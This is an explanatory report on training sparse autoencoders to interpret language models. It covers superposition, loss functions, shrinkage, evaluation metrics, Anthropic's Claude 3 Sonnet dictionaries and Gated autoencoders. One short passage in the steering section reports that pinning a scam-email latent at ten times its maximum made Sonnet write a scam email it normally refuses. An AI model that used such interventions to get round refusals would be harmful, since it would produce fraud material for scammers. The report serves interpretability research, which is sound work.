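# Training sparse autoencoders on large language models, and whether their features stay interpretable at scale

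## How a sparse autoencoder works and how its latents are judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret a larger one, called the subject model, which in this report is always a language model. The subject model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and nobody can tell by looking what most of those numbers represent. The SAE is trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry represents one thing, such as Arabic script or a legal citation.

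*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematics to signal processing and vision research of the 1990s, when Mallat and Zhang introduced sparse coding over an oversized dictionary and Olshausen and Field showed how to learn the dictionary from data. Two papers from autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), drew wide attention to the approach for language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the move to full-size commercial models to 2024, when Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed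 138 studies, many of which disagree about how valuable the dictionary entries are.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE. A *feature* is a property that the subject model represents. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which obscures the empirical question of whether a given latent matches any feature.

### The residual stream and its neurons

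A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a running sum. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds its output to the vector. A feed-forward block then processes the result and adds its own output:

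x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The *residual stream* is the vector that accumulates these additions. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The residual stream holds 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the small open models that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

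A *neuron* is one number in the middle of a feed-forward block, just after a non-linear function has acted on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying such a function gives researchers a reason to inspect neurons one at a time. Without it, one could rotate the whole vector, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and get a network with identical outputs, so no axis would be more likely than any other to be meaningful. The residual stream can be rotated in this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it lacks a "privileged basis", and there is no reason to expect its seventeenth number, for example, to mean anything by itself.

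There is reason to expect individual neurons to be interpretable, but most are not. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues examined, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, while a unit that fires for only one recognisable thing is *monosemantic*.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space can have only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions a space can have grows exponentially with its dimension.

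Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in toy networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon.

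*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows why rarity matters so much. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h is read as f₁, and the positive part of −h as f₂. This readout fails only when both features are present, because then h = 0 and both look absent. That happens with probability p², which is one token in ten thousand at p = 0.01. A purely linear readout never explains more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become. Taking the positive part, which is the ReLU function, makes the storage usable, and the encoder of an SAE contains the same function.

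Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a real model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions still don't overlap. They therefore define superposition by the directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic because this lowers the prediction loss. With one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires for one feature, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for two. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what their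 toy results imply for real networks.

An SAE relies on only part of the hypothesis, that activations are approximately sums of a few directions from a large fixed set. This is a working assumption, and how far real models satisfy it is still an open question.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the activation vector of one token, with d numbers in it. In the form that Gao and colleagues give, the standard ReLU autoencoder computes

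z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here n is the *width*, the total number of latents, usually several times d or far more. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows of d numbers, and each row is a direction that the encoder compares with the activation. The vector b_enc holds one offset per latent, which makes that latent easier or harder to switch on. The result z lists the n latent activations, none of them negative. A latent *fires* on a token when its entry in z is above zero, and its value just before the ReLU is its *pre-activation*. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction x̂, in proportion to its activation. The SAE subtracts the constant vector b_pre at the start and adds it back at the end.

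Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ. Raising λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of latents active on a token, but L0 changes in discrete jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. They penalize the L1 sum instead.

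The SAE can lower the penalty without activating fewer latents. For example, it can double the length of a decoder column and halve the corresponding activation, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column at one.

The encoder, a single matrix followed by a ReLU, is a crude way to find a sparse combination. The exact problem is NP-hard, and stronger algorithms for it exist. Bricken and colleagues preferred the crude encoder because it can run on billions of activations and is about as powerful as the subject model's own layers. A stronger algorithm might find structure that the subject model cannot use.

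The two 2023 papers trained SAEs on different kinds of activations. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of the two Pythia models, using SAEs with "tied" weights, meaning that the decoder was the transpose of the encoder. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model and trained SAEs on them with widths from 512 to 131,072.

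### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that drove much of the later work on training methods. Consider a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and let x now be a single number, the true strength of the feature on some token. If the latent's activation is a, the loss is

(x − a)² + λa

The derivative of the loss with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, and setting it to zero gives a = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at a = 0.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. At the correct value, a = 1, the loss is 0.40, so minimizing the loss makes the SAE underestimate the activation.

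The sparsity penalty lowers a latent's activation by λ/2 whatever the feature's strength, so weak features lose proportionally more. When λ is 0.4, a feature of strength 0.3 comes out as 0.1, and any feature weaker than 0.2 comes out as zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this systematic underestimation of latent activations *shrinkage*, and they developed the Gated autoencoder to try to remove it.

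Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for activation shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusted only the activation sizes to minimize reconstruction error. In ReLU autoencoders, the adjusted values were higher on average, as the derivation predicts, and both the reconstruction and the subject model's predictions improved.

### A two-token example

A toy SAE with five latents is enough to compare the training methods. Suppose that its encoder produces these pre-activations on two tokens:

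| | Pre-activations | After ReLU | Latents that fire (L0) | Sum of activations (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Token B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 4 | 1.5 |

Four latents fire on each token, but their activations are distributed differently. On token A, two latents account for almost nine tenths of the total activation. On token B, the strongest latent is weaker than the second strongest on token A. An activation of 0.1 may reflect a real feature that is weakly present, or it may be interference from a neighbouring direction, and a threshold at zero keeps both. A higher λ in training would set more of the weak latents to zero, but it would also shrink the strong ones.

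### Three things that can grow

"Scale" can refer to the size of the subject model, the width of the SAE or the number of tokens used to train the SAE, and one can increase without the others. Bricken and colleagues widened the SAE 256-fold while keeping the same tiny subject model. They also reported that more training data made latents subjectively sharper. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, a larger subject model needs a wider SAE to reach the same reconstruction error, and that a wider SAE needs more tokens before training converges.

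Widening the autoencoder also causes problems. Some latents go dead, meaning they stop firing altogether. Others split into more specific ones, as when separate latents for algebra and geometry replace one for mathematics. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, study this *feature splitting* together with *absorption*, where a general latent doesn't fire because a more specific one fires in its place. Anyone claiming that latents stay interpretable "at scale" therefore needs to specify which quantity grew.

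### Measuring the reconstruction

*Reconstruction error* is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², usually divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation. A ratio of zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. *Explained variance* is one minus this ratio.

*Downstream loss* measures how well the subject model predicts the next token when the same reconstruction, x̂, replaces x at the chosen layer and the remaining layers run on from there. The two measures can diverge because a component that is small in the activation may matter a good deal for the prediction.

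Researchers often convert downstream loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 100% is the loss of the untouched model and 0% is its loss when the activations the SAE reconstructs are set to zero. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and their widest recovered 94.5%. Gao and colleagues distrust this measure for the residual stream, because setting the whole stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage.

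In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe a deeper problem with treating low error as the goal. An SAE of infinite width could have a latent in every possible direction. It could then reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single latent, by scaling the one that points the same way. With zero error and an L0 of one, it would look like the best possible SAE on both of the usual measures. But it would be useless, because it would only list the possible activations without showing what they have in common. For example, a French sentence about a dog and a French sentence about a horse would each get their own latent, with nothing to show that both are in French.

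Real SAEs are finite, but the example shows that a better balance between error and sparsity does not guarantee more meaningful latents. Bricken and colleagues had already looked for a single, easily measured number to guide their work. They tried the total information in the activations and the dictionary, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they used several signals instead, including manual inspection.

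### Judging a single latent

The oldest test is human inspection. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author rated latents and neurons blind, using a rubric that covered the rater's confidence, the fit between the explanation and the activations, the effect on the output, and specificity. The study divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing when only their strongest examples are inspected. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form even a hypothesis. The median latent interval scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it rests on a single rater who was also an author, and the explanations fit less well at low activations.

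People cannot rate millions of latents. The *automated interpretability score*, which OpenAI researchers devised in 2023 for neurons, hands the job to a language model:

1. Collect passages on which the latent fires.
2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what they share.
3. Give a language model only that description and have it predict the latent's activation, token by token, on other passages.
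4. Score the latent by the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Cunningham and colleagues published results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, where the order is arbitrary. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description at all. On average, their latents scored higher than the raw axes of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be easier to understand by their effect on the output, which the describing model isn't shown.

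The choice of passages in step 3 changes what the score measures. If half are the latent's strongest examples and half are random text, the predictor only has to distinguish strong activation from none. Bricken and colleagues used a harder test, drawing half of their passages from across the activation range, and still found that latents scored well above neurons.

Gao and colleagues also object that a description's score depends mostly on recall, not precision. If a description is treated as a rule that predicts when a latent fires, *recall* is the share of the latent's firings that the rule covers, and *precision* is the share of the rule's predictions on which the latent fires. In their example, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but its description is "fires on 'stop'". If a corpus contains "stop" 100 times and 20 of these follow "don't" or "can't", the description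 gets a high score because its recall is 100%, even though its precision is only 20%. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because the latents of wider SAEs are rarer and more specific, and a loose description is easier to mistake for a good one.

A latent for Arabic script in the one-layer model illustrates both quantities. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, so the description had a recall of 81%. This figure rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% at high activations. However, the latent did not fire on the prefix "al-" in five of the sampled texts, and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. A latent's *sensitivity* is how reliably it fires on new text that fits its description. A reader who sees only passages where the latent was active will not notice poor sensitivity.

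All of these tests concern when a latent fires. Testing whether the subject model uses the latent's direction requires an intervention. One can *ablate* a latent, by subtracting its contribution from the activation, or *pin* it at a high value, and then observe how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fired on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the score of a following "s". Results like these are some evidence that the model uses these directions, because the SAE's training doesn't use the model's output.

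Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the latent with the damage from losing whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the original activation x and adding only the change due to the edit, which gives x + W_dec(z′ − z), where z and z′ are the latent activations before and after the edit. Even then, an edit can change the model's answer through a direction the model wasn't using to produce it. They describe a case in which the intervention activated a dormant pathway, while the model had been reaching its answers some other way.

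## The L1 penalty scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had worked on a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether their method would work on a model of commercial size. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in public use. Sonnet is Anthropic's medium-sized model, though Anthropic does not disclose its size. They kept the ReLU encoder and the L1 penalty and made the dictionary much wider.

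Anthropic's researchers trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than the feed-forward layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. They also suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so an SAE trained on it can capture such a feature as a single unit, except for any part that later layers add.

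The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, or about 1, 4 and 34 million.

### Decoder lengths inside the penalty

Cunningham and colleagues had fixed every decoder column's length at one to keep the SAE from evading the L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is column i of the decoder. Doubling its length and halving zᵢ now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic's informal bulletin *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) gives the full training procedure and calls this change to the penalty probably the most important since the one-layer study. The procedure also rescales all activations by a single constant, so that a given λ has roughly the same effect for subject models of different sizes. It raises λ from zero to its final value, which was 5 for Sonnet, over the first 5% of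 training.

The bulletin has results for several values of λ on small models. These are for the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, with 131,072 latents:

| λ | L0 | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

The table doesn't show which row is best, because losses computed with different λ are not comparable. The team picked the λ whose latents were most useful in later analysis.

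### Dividing a compute budget

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to its width times the number of training steps. Four times the compute is enough for a dictionary four times as wide, or one twice as wide trained for twice as many steps. In the April bulletin, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues looked for the best split between width and steps. They trained many SAEs of different widths and durations on the four-layer transformer and noted which combination reached the lowest loss for each compute budget.

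Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep in the Sonnet study. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so multiplying the budget by a fixed factor cut the loss by a roughly fixed proportion. The best width and number of steps also followed power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used these trends to set the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run, and extrapolated a similar trend to choose learning rates.

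They optimized the training loss, which is only a proxy for interpretability. With λ at 5, low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable latents, but the April bulletin warned that the relationship is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale".

### Two thirds of the largest dictionary was dead

All three SAEs had an average L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. Templeton and colleagues report only these shared bounds, which do not show how much either measure changed with dictionary size. The training loss fell as the dictionaries grew. Joel Burget, in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), cited a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models. The researcher Joseph Bloom replied that the true number might be very high.

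*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the share of dead latents at each width, counting a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Increasing the width 32-fold produced only about 11 times as many working latents. A month earlier, the team had reported that fewer than 1% of latents died under its recipe and that it had reached widths in the single-digit millions without trouble. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents.

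### A model rates the latents

The main test of individual latents measured *specificity*, meaning whether the concept in a latent's description is present when the latent fires. For each latent, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the description was unrelated to the passage, and a 3 meant that it cleanly identified the text on which the latent fired.

Templeton and colleagues applied the test in detail to four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and tourist attractions. Opus rated all four descriptions highly consistent with the text at the strongest activations, but scores fell as activations weakened. The bridge latent, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges elsewhere. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet uses weak activations to represent related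 ideas, or whether the SAE had failed to separate neighbouring features.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher from another team that trains SAEs objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge". The researcher estimated by eye from the published graph that the name describes the latent only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of its firings. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and that setting weak ones to zero worsens reconstruction only slightly. That is a reasonable defence if the latent is used to steer the model, but anyone using it as a detector would need to choose a threshold well above zero.

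Sensitivity, meaning whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present, was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept, and a latent may represent something narrower than its description suggests. In one basic check, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

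### Latents against neurons

Templeton and colleagues picked the four latents by hand and say these are not representative. They tested randomly chosen latents by comparing them with Sonnet's neurons in several ways.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" first checked whether the SAE's latents merely duplicated individual neurons. For a random subset of latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary, it computed each latent's correlation with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

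*Scaling Monosemanticity* then compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons using an automated interpretability score. Claude 3 Opus described each latent or neuron, then predicted its activations from the description. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Random latents also scored higher than neurons in the previous layer on the 0-to-3 rubric.

This comparison is the study's best evidence that latents in a large model are interpretable in general, but neurons are an easy baseline to beat, as Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings had shown. The text also doesn't make clear which dictionary the 100 latents came from, so we can't tell whether latents in the 34-million dictionary are as easy to interpret as those in the 1-million dictionary.

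### Changing Sonnet's behavior

To test whether Sonnet uses these directions, Templeton and colleagues fixed one latent at a chosen value at every token, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, and ran the rest of the model. They expressed the chosen value as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the training data.

Setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation led Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a latent for scam emails to 10 times its maximum led Sonnet to write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

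The most careful case study concerns a latent for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable in Python, and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on a misspelled word in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. When the prompt contained correct code, setting the latent to 3 times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message. When the code was faulty, setting it to −5 times its maximum made Sonnet predict the output that the code would have produced without the bug. With the same negative setting and an extra marker for a new line of code at the end of the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly, though this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

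The interventions usually needed activations outside their natural range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related latents normally fire together, while the experiment changes only one. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, Sonnet tended to repeat a single token indefinitely.

Templeton and colleagues also compared seven latents with simpler steering vectors. Each vector was the average activation on one or two texts containing a concept minus the average on texts without it. The vectors worked about as well as the latents in two cases and failed in the other five. But all seven latents had already been shown to steer the model successfully, and the vectors were made from very few examples. They accept that with more examples the simpler method may do as well or better.

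Templeton and colleagues also tested which latents affected Sonnet's answers by setting each one to zero. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the five latents that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like the steps of the inference. Several were far from the most active, with the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th, so looking only at the strongest activations would have missed much of what drove the answer. They call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

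Lindsey had run a more systematic test on the four-layer transformer for the April bulletin. He removed or doubled the activations of a sample of latents and compared how much this damaged the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of the same size. The preliminary results suggested that latent directions have unusually strong effects on the output.

### Rare concepts need wider dictionaries

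Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts have their own latent. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions specifically identified the concept.

Sonnet can list every London borough, but even the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still have represented the others through combinations of broader latents, just as a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state could together specify New York City.

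Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. "Scaling Monosemanticity" tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely usually did not. The frequency at which concepts began to have latents was similar across categories and fell as the dictionary grew.

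The threshold frequency, at which a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent, was slightly below 1/N for a dictionary with N live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than one occurrence per 12 million tokens. The curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents. Finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens should therefore require about a billion live latents.

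Sonnet may represent rare concepts less distinctly than common ones, or the SAE may have seen too few examples of the rare concepts. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the SAE's training data closely resembled Sonnet's own.

Under this rule, if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the data needed for N latents grows in proportion to N. Compute is proportional to width times data, so it would grow as N², and ten times as many latents would take about a hundred times the compute. Templeton and colleagues think Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contain. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, which they call untenable.

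Besides reaching rarer concepts, the wider dictionaries showed feature splitting. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. By contrast, a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Even for a complete dictionary, there would be no agreed standard for checking whether the latents are the right ones. Templeton and colleagues also believed that shrinkage was significantly harming their SAEs. The version of the paper that Anthropic posted to arXiv in May 2026 does not change the training setup, widths or dead-latent figures. Its added abstract repeats that the set of latents is incomplete and that rigorous tests of their faithfulness to the model's computations are lacking.

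### Anthropic replaces the penalty

Anthropic had already tried to reduce shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty with one based on tanh, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The change improved reconstruction at a given L0, but the latents seemed harder to interpret, and the team abandoned it.

In June 2024 Anthropic tested two methods from other laboratories, Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, while TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest latents on each token. Both reconstructed activations much better than the L1 version at similar L0. Members of the team then rated 100 latents without knowing which method had produced them, and found no discernible difference in quality. The displays they saw left out the weakest activations, whose patterns would have revealed the method.

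TopK and the tanh penalty both produced more latents that fire very often. In a TopK run with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. At k = 20, the frequent latents were less of a concern. The team concluded that it may have judged the tanh penalty too harshly for producing many frequent latents.

By January 2025, Anthropic had replaced the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty. The recipe in *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines it with JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own learned firing threshold. For a decoder column of length one, the penalty on an activation a is proportional to tanh(4a), which is 0.38 at a = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at a = 1 and a = 3. An L1 penalty would be three times as large for an activation of 3 as for one of 1. The tanh penalty is nearly the same for both, so it puts almost no pressure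 on strong activations to shrink. The recipe also applies a small penalty to latents that do not fire, which the team found extremely helpful against dead latents.

Anthropic's next large project, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model rather than reconstruct a single activation. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, so a single latent can represent a feature that the model spreads over several layers. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used ordinary ReLU "rather than JumpReLU" for simplicity, which implies that Anthropic's transcoders had kept JumpReLU's learned thresholds.

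## Gated autoencoders

While Anthropic was widening its dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind were working on the penalty. In a ReLU encoder, one number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty helps the encoder detect which latents should fire, but it also shrinks the estimate of how strongly they fire.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used separate paths through the encoder to detect which features are active and to estimate how strongly, and applied the sparsity penalty only to detection. They presented a revised version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, at NeurIPS later that year.

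### The trouble with a single threshold

An appendix to the April version gives a toy example in which a ReLU fails even without a penalty. A feature is present half the time. When it is present, the activation's component along the latent's direction averages about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features makes the component vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

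A ReLU latent's output is proportional to how far the input's component along the feature's direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the output is accurate when the feature is present, but the latent also fires on half of the tokens where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to about 16% of those tokens, but it also subtracts 1 from the output, so a component of 2 gives an output of 1. Doubling the output corrects that value, but a component of 3 then gives 4, and a component of 1.5 gives 1. The latent therefore needs separate values for the threshold at which it fires and the point from which it measures the component.

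### Two paths through the encoder

The Gated SAE computes, for an activation x,

π = W_gate(x − b_pre) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_pre) + b_mag)

zᵢ = mᵢ if πᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The first line is the gate path. Only the sign of πᵢ affects the output, and latent i fires if πᵢ is positive. The second line is the magnitude path, which sets the activation of every latent whose gate is open. The decoder is the same as before.

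Two separate encoder matrices would make the whole SAE about 50% larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by making each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the same row of W_gate:

row i of W_mag = exp(rᵢ) × row i of W_gate

Because the two paths share weights, they use the same direction for a given latent and differ only in scale and offset. A gated SAE with n latents therefore needs just 2n more parameters than an ordinary SAE, one rescaling factor and one extra offset per latent. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each path on a one-layer model, the results were slightly worse, despite the greater flexibility.

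### A ReLU with a jump

With shared weights, the two paths collapse into one. Let yᵢ be the magnitude path's value for latent i just before its ReLU. Multiplying πᵢ by the positive number exp(rᵢ) doesn't change its sign, and the result differs from yᵢ only by a constant. The condition πᵢ > 0 is therefore the same as

yᵢ > θᵢ, where θᵢ = b_mag,i − exp(rᵢ) b_gate,i

For a positive θᵢ, the latent outputs zero up to the threshold and the full value of yᵢ above it. This is the JumpReLU function that Anthropic later adopted.

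Suppose that every latent in the two-token example has a threshold of 0.5. An ordinary ReLU encoder can select the same latents if one lowers all its offsets by 0.5, but it then reports smaller activations:

| Encoder | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU with offsets lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

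The gated encoder keeps two latents on token A and one on token B, without shrinking their activations. In a trained SAE, each latent has its own threshold. If the second latent's threshold were 0.25, it would also fire on token B, with an activation of 0.3.

### How the gate learns

The gate is a step function, whose slope is zero on both sides of the step. Gradient descent therefore gets no information about whether opening or closing a gate would improve the reconstruction. The training loss works around this with two extra terms that use the positive part of π, which does have a slope:

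L = ‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term of the loss is the usual reconstruction error, which trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The second is the L1 penalty, which now applies to the gate's values, not the magnitudes. On its own, this penalty would only push gates towards closing. The third term counters this by penalizing the error when the decoder reconstructs x from the gate's values, so a gate that stays shut when its feature is present raises the loss.

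The penalty still shrinks the gate's values because it acts on them directly. If the third term could adjust the decoder, the decoder would partly adapt to these shrunken values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a frozen copy of the decoder in that term, so the gradient reaches the gate but not the decoder's weights. Unfreezing the copy made the one-layer results worse.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* found the third term rather unprincipled and noted that the last two terms together are the ordinary L1 loss, except that the decoder is frozen. In effect, the method trains an ordinary SAE encoder inside the new one, uses it to select latents, and discards its estimates of how strongly they activate.

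In the first section's single-latent calculation, with λ = 0.4, the penalty shrank features of strength 1 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1. In a Gated SAE, only the gate's values shrink this way. Both are still positive, so both gates open, and the magnitude path can output 1 and 0.3. Features weaker than 0.2 still come out as zero, so the penalty still determines which weak features the SAE misses.

The third term requires running the decoder twice, which adds 50% to the compute for each training step. Total training time usually grows by far less, because much of it is spent generating or loading the subject model's activations.

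### Half as many active latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method on three models. The smallest was GELU-1L, a one-layer model on which they reconstructed neuron activations, as Bricken and colleagues had done. At five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of the base version of Gemma-7B, they trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, the output of the feed-forward block and the output of the attention heads. The Gated SAEs for Gemma had 131,072 latents. The L1 baselines had 196,608, to make up for using less compute per training step.

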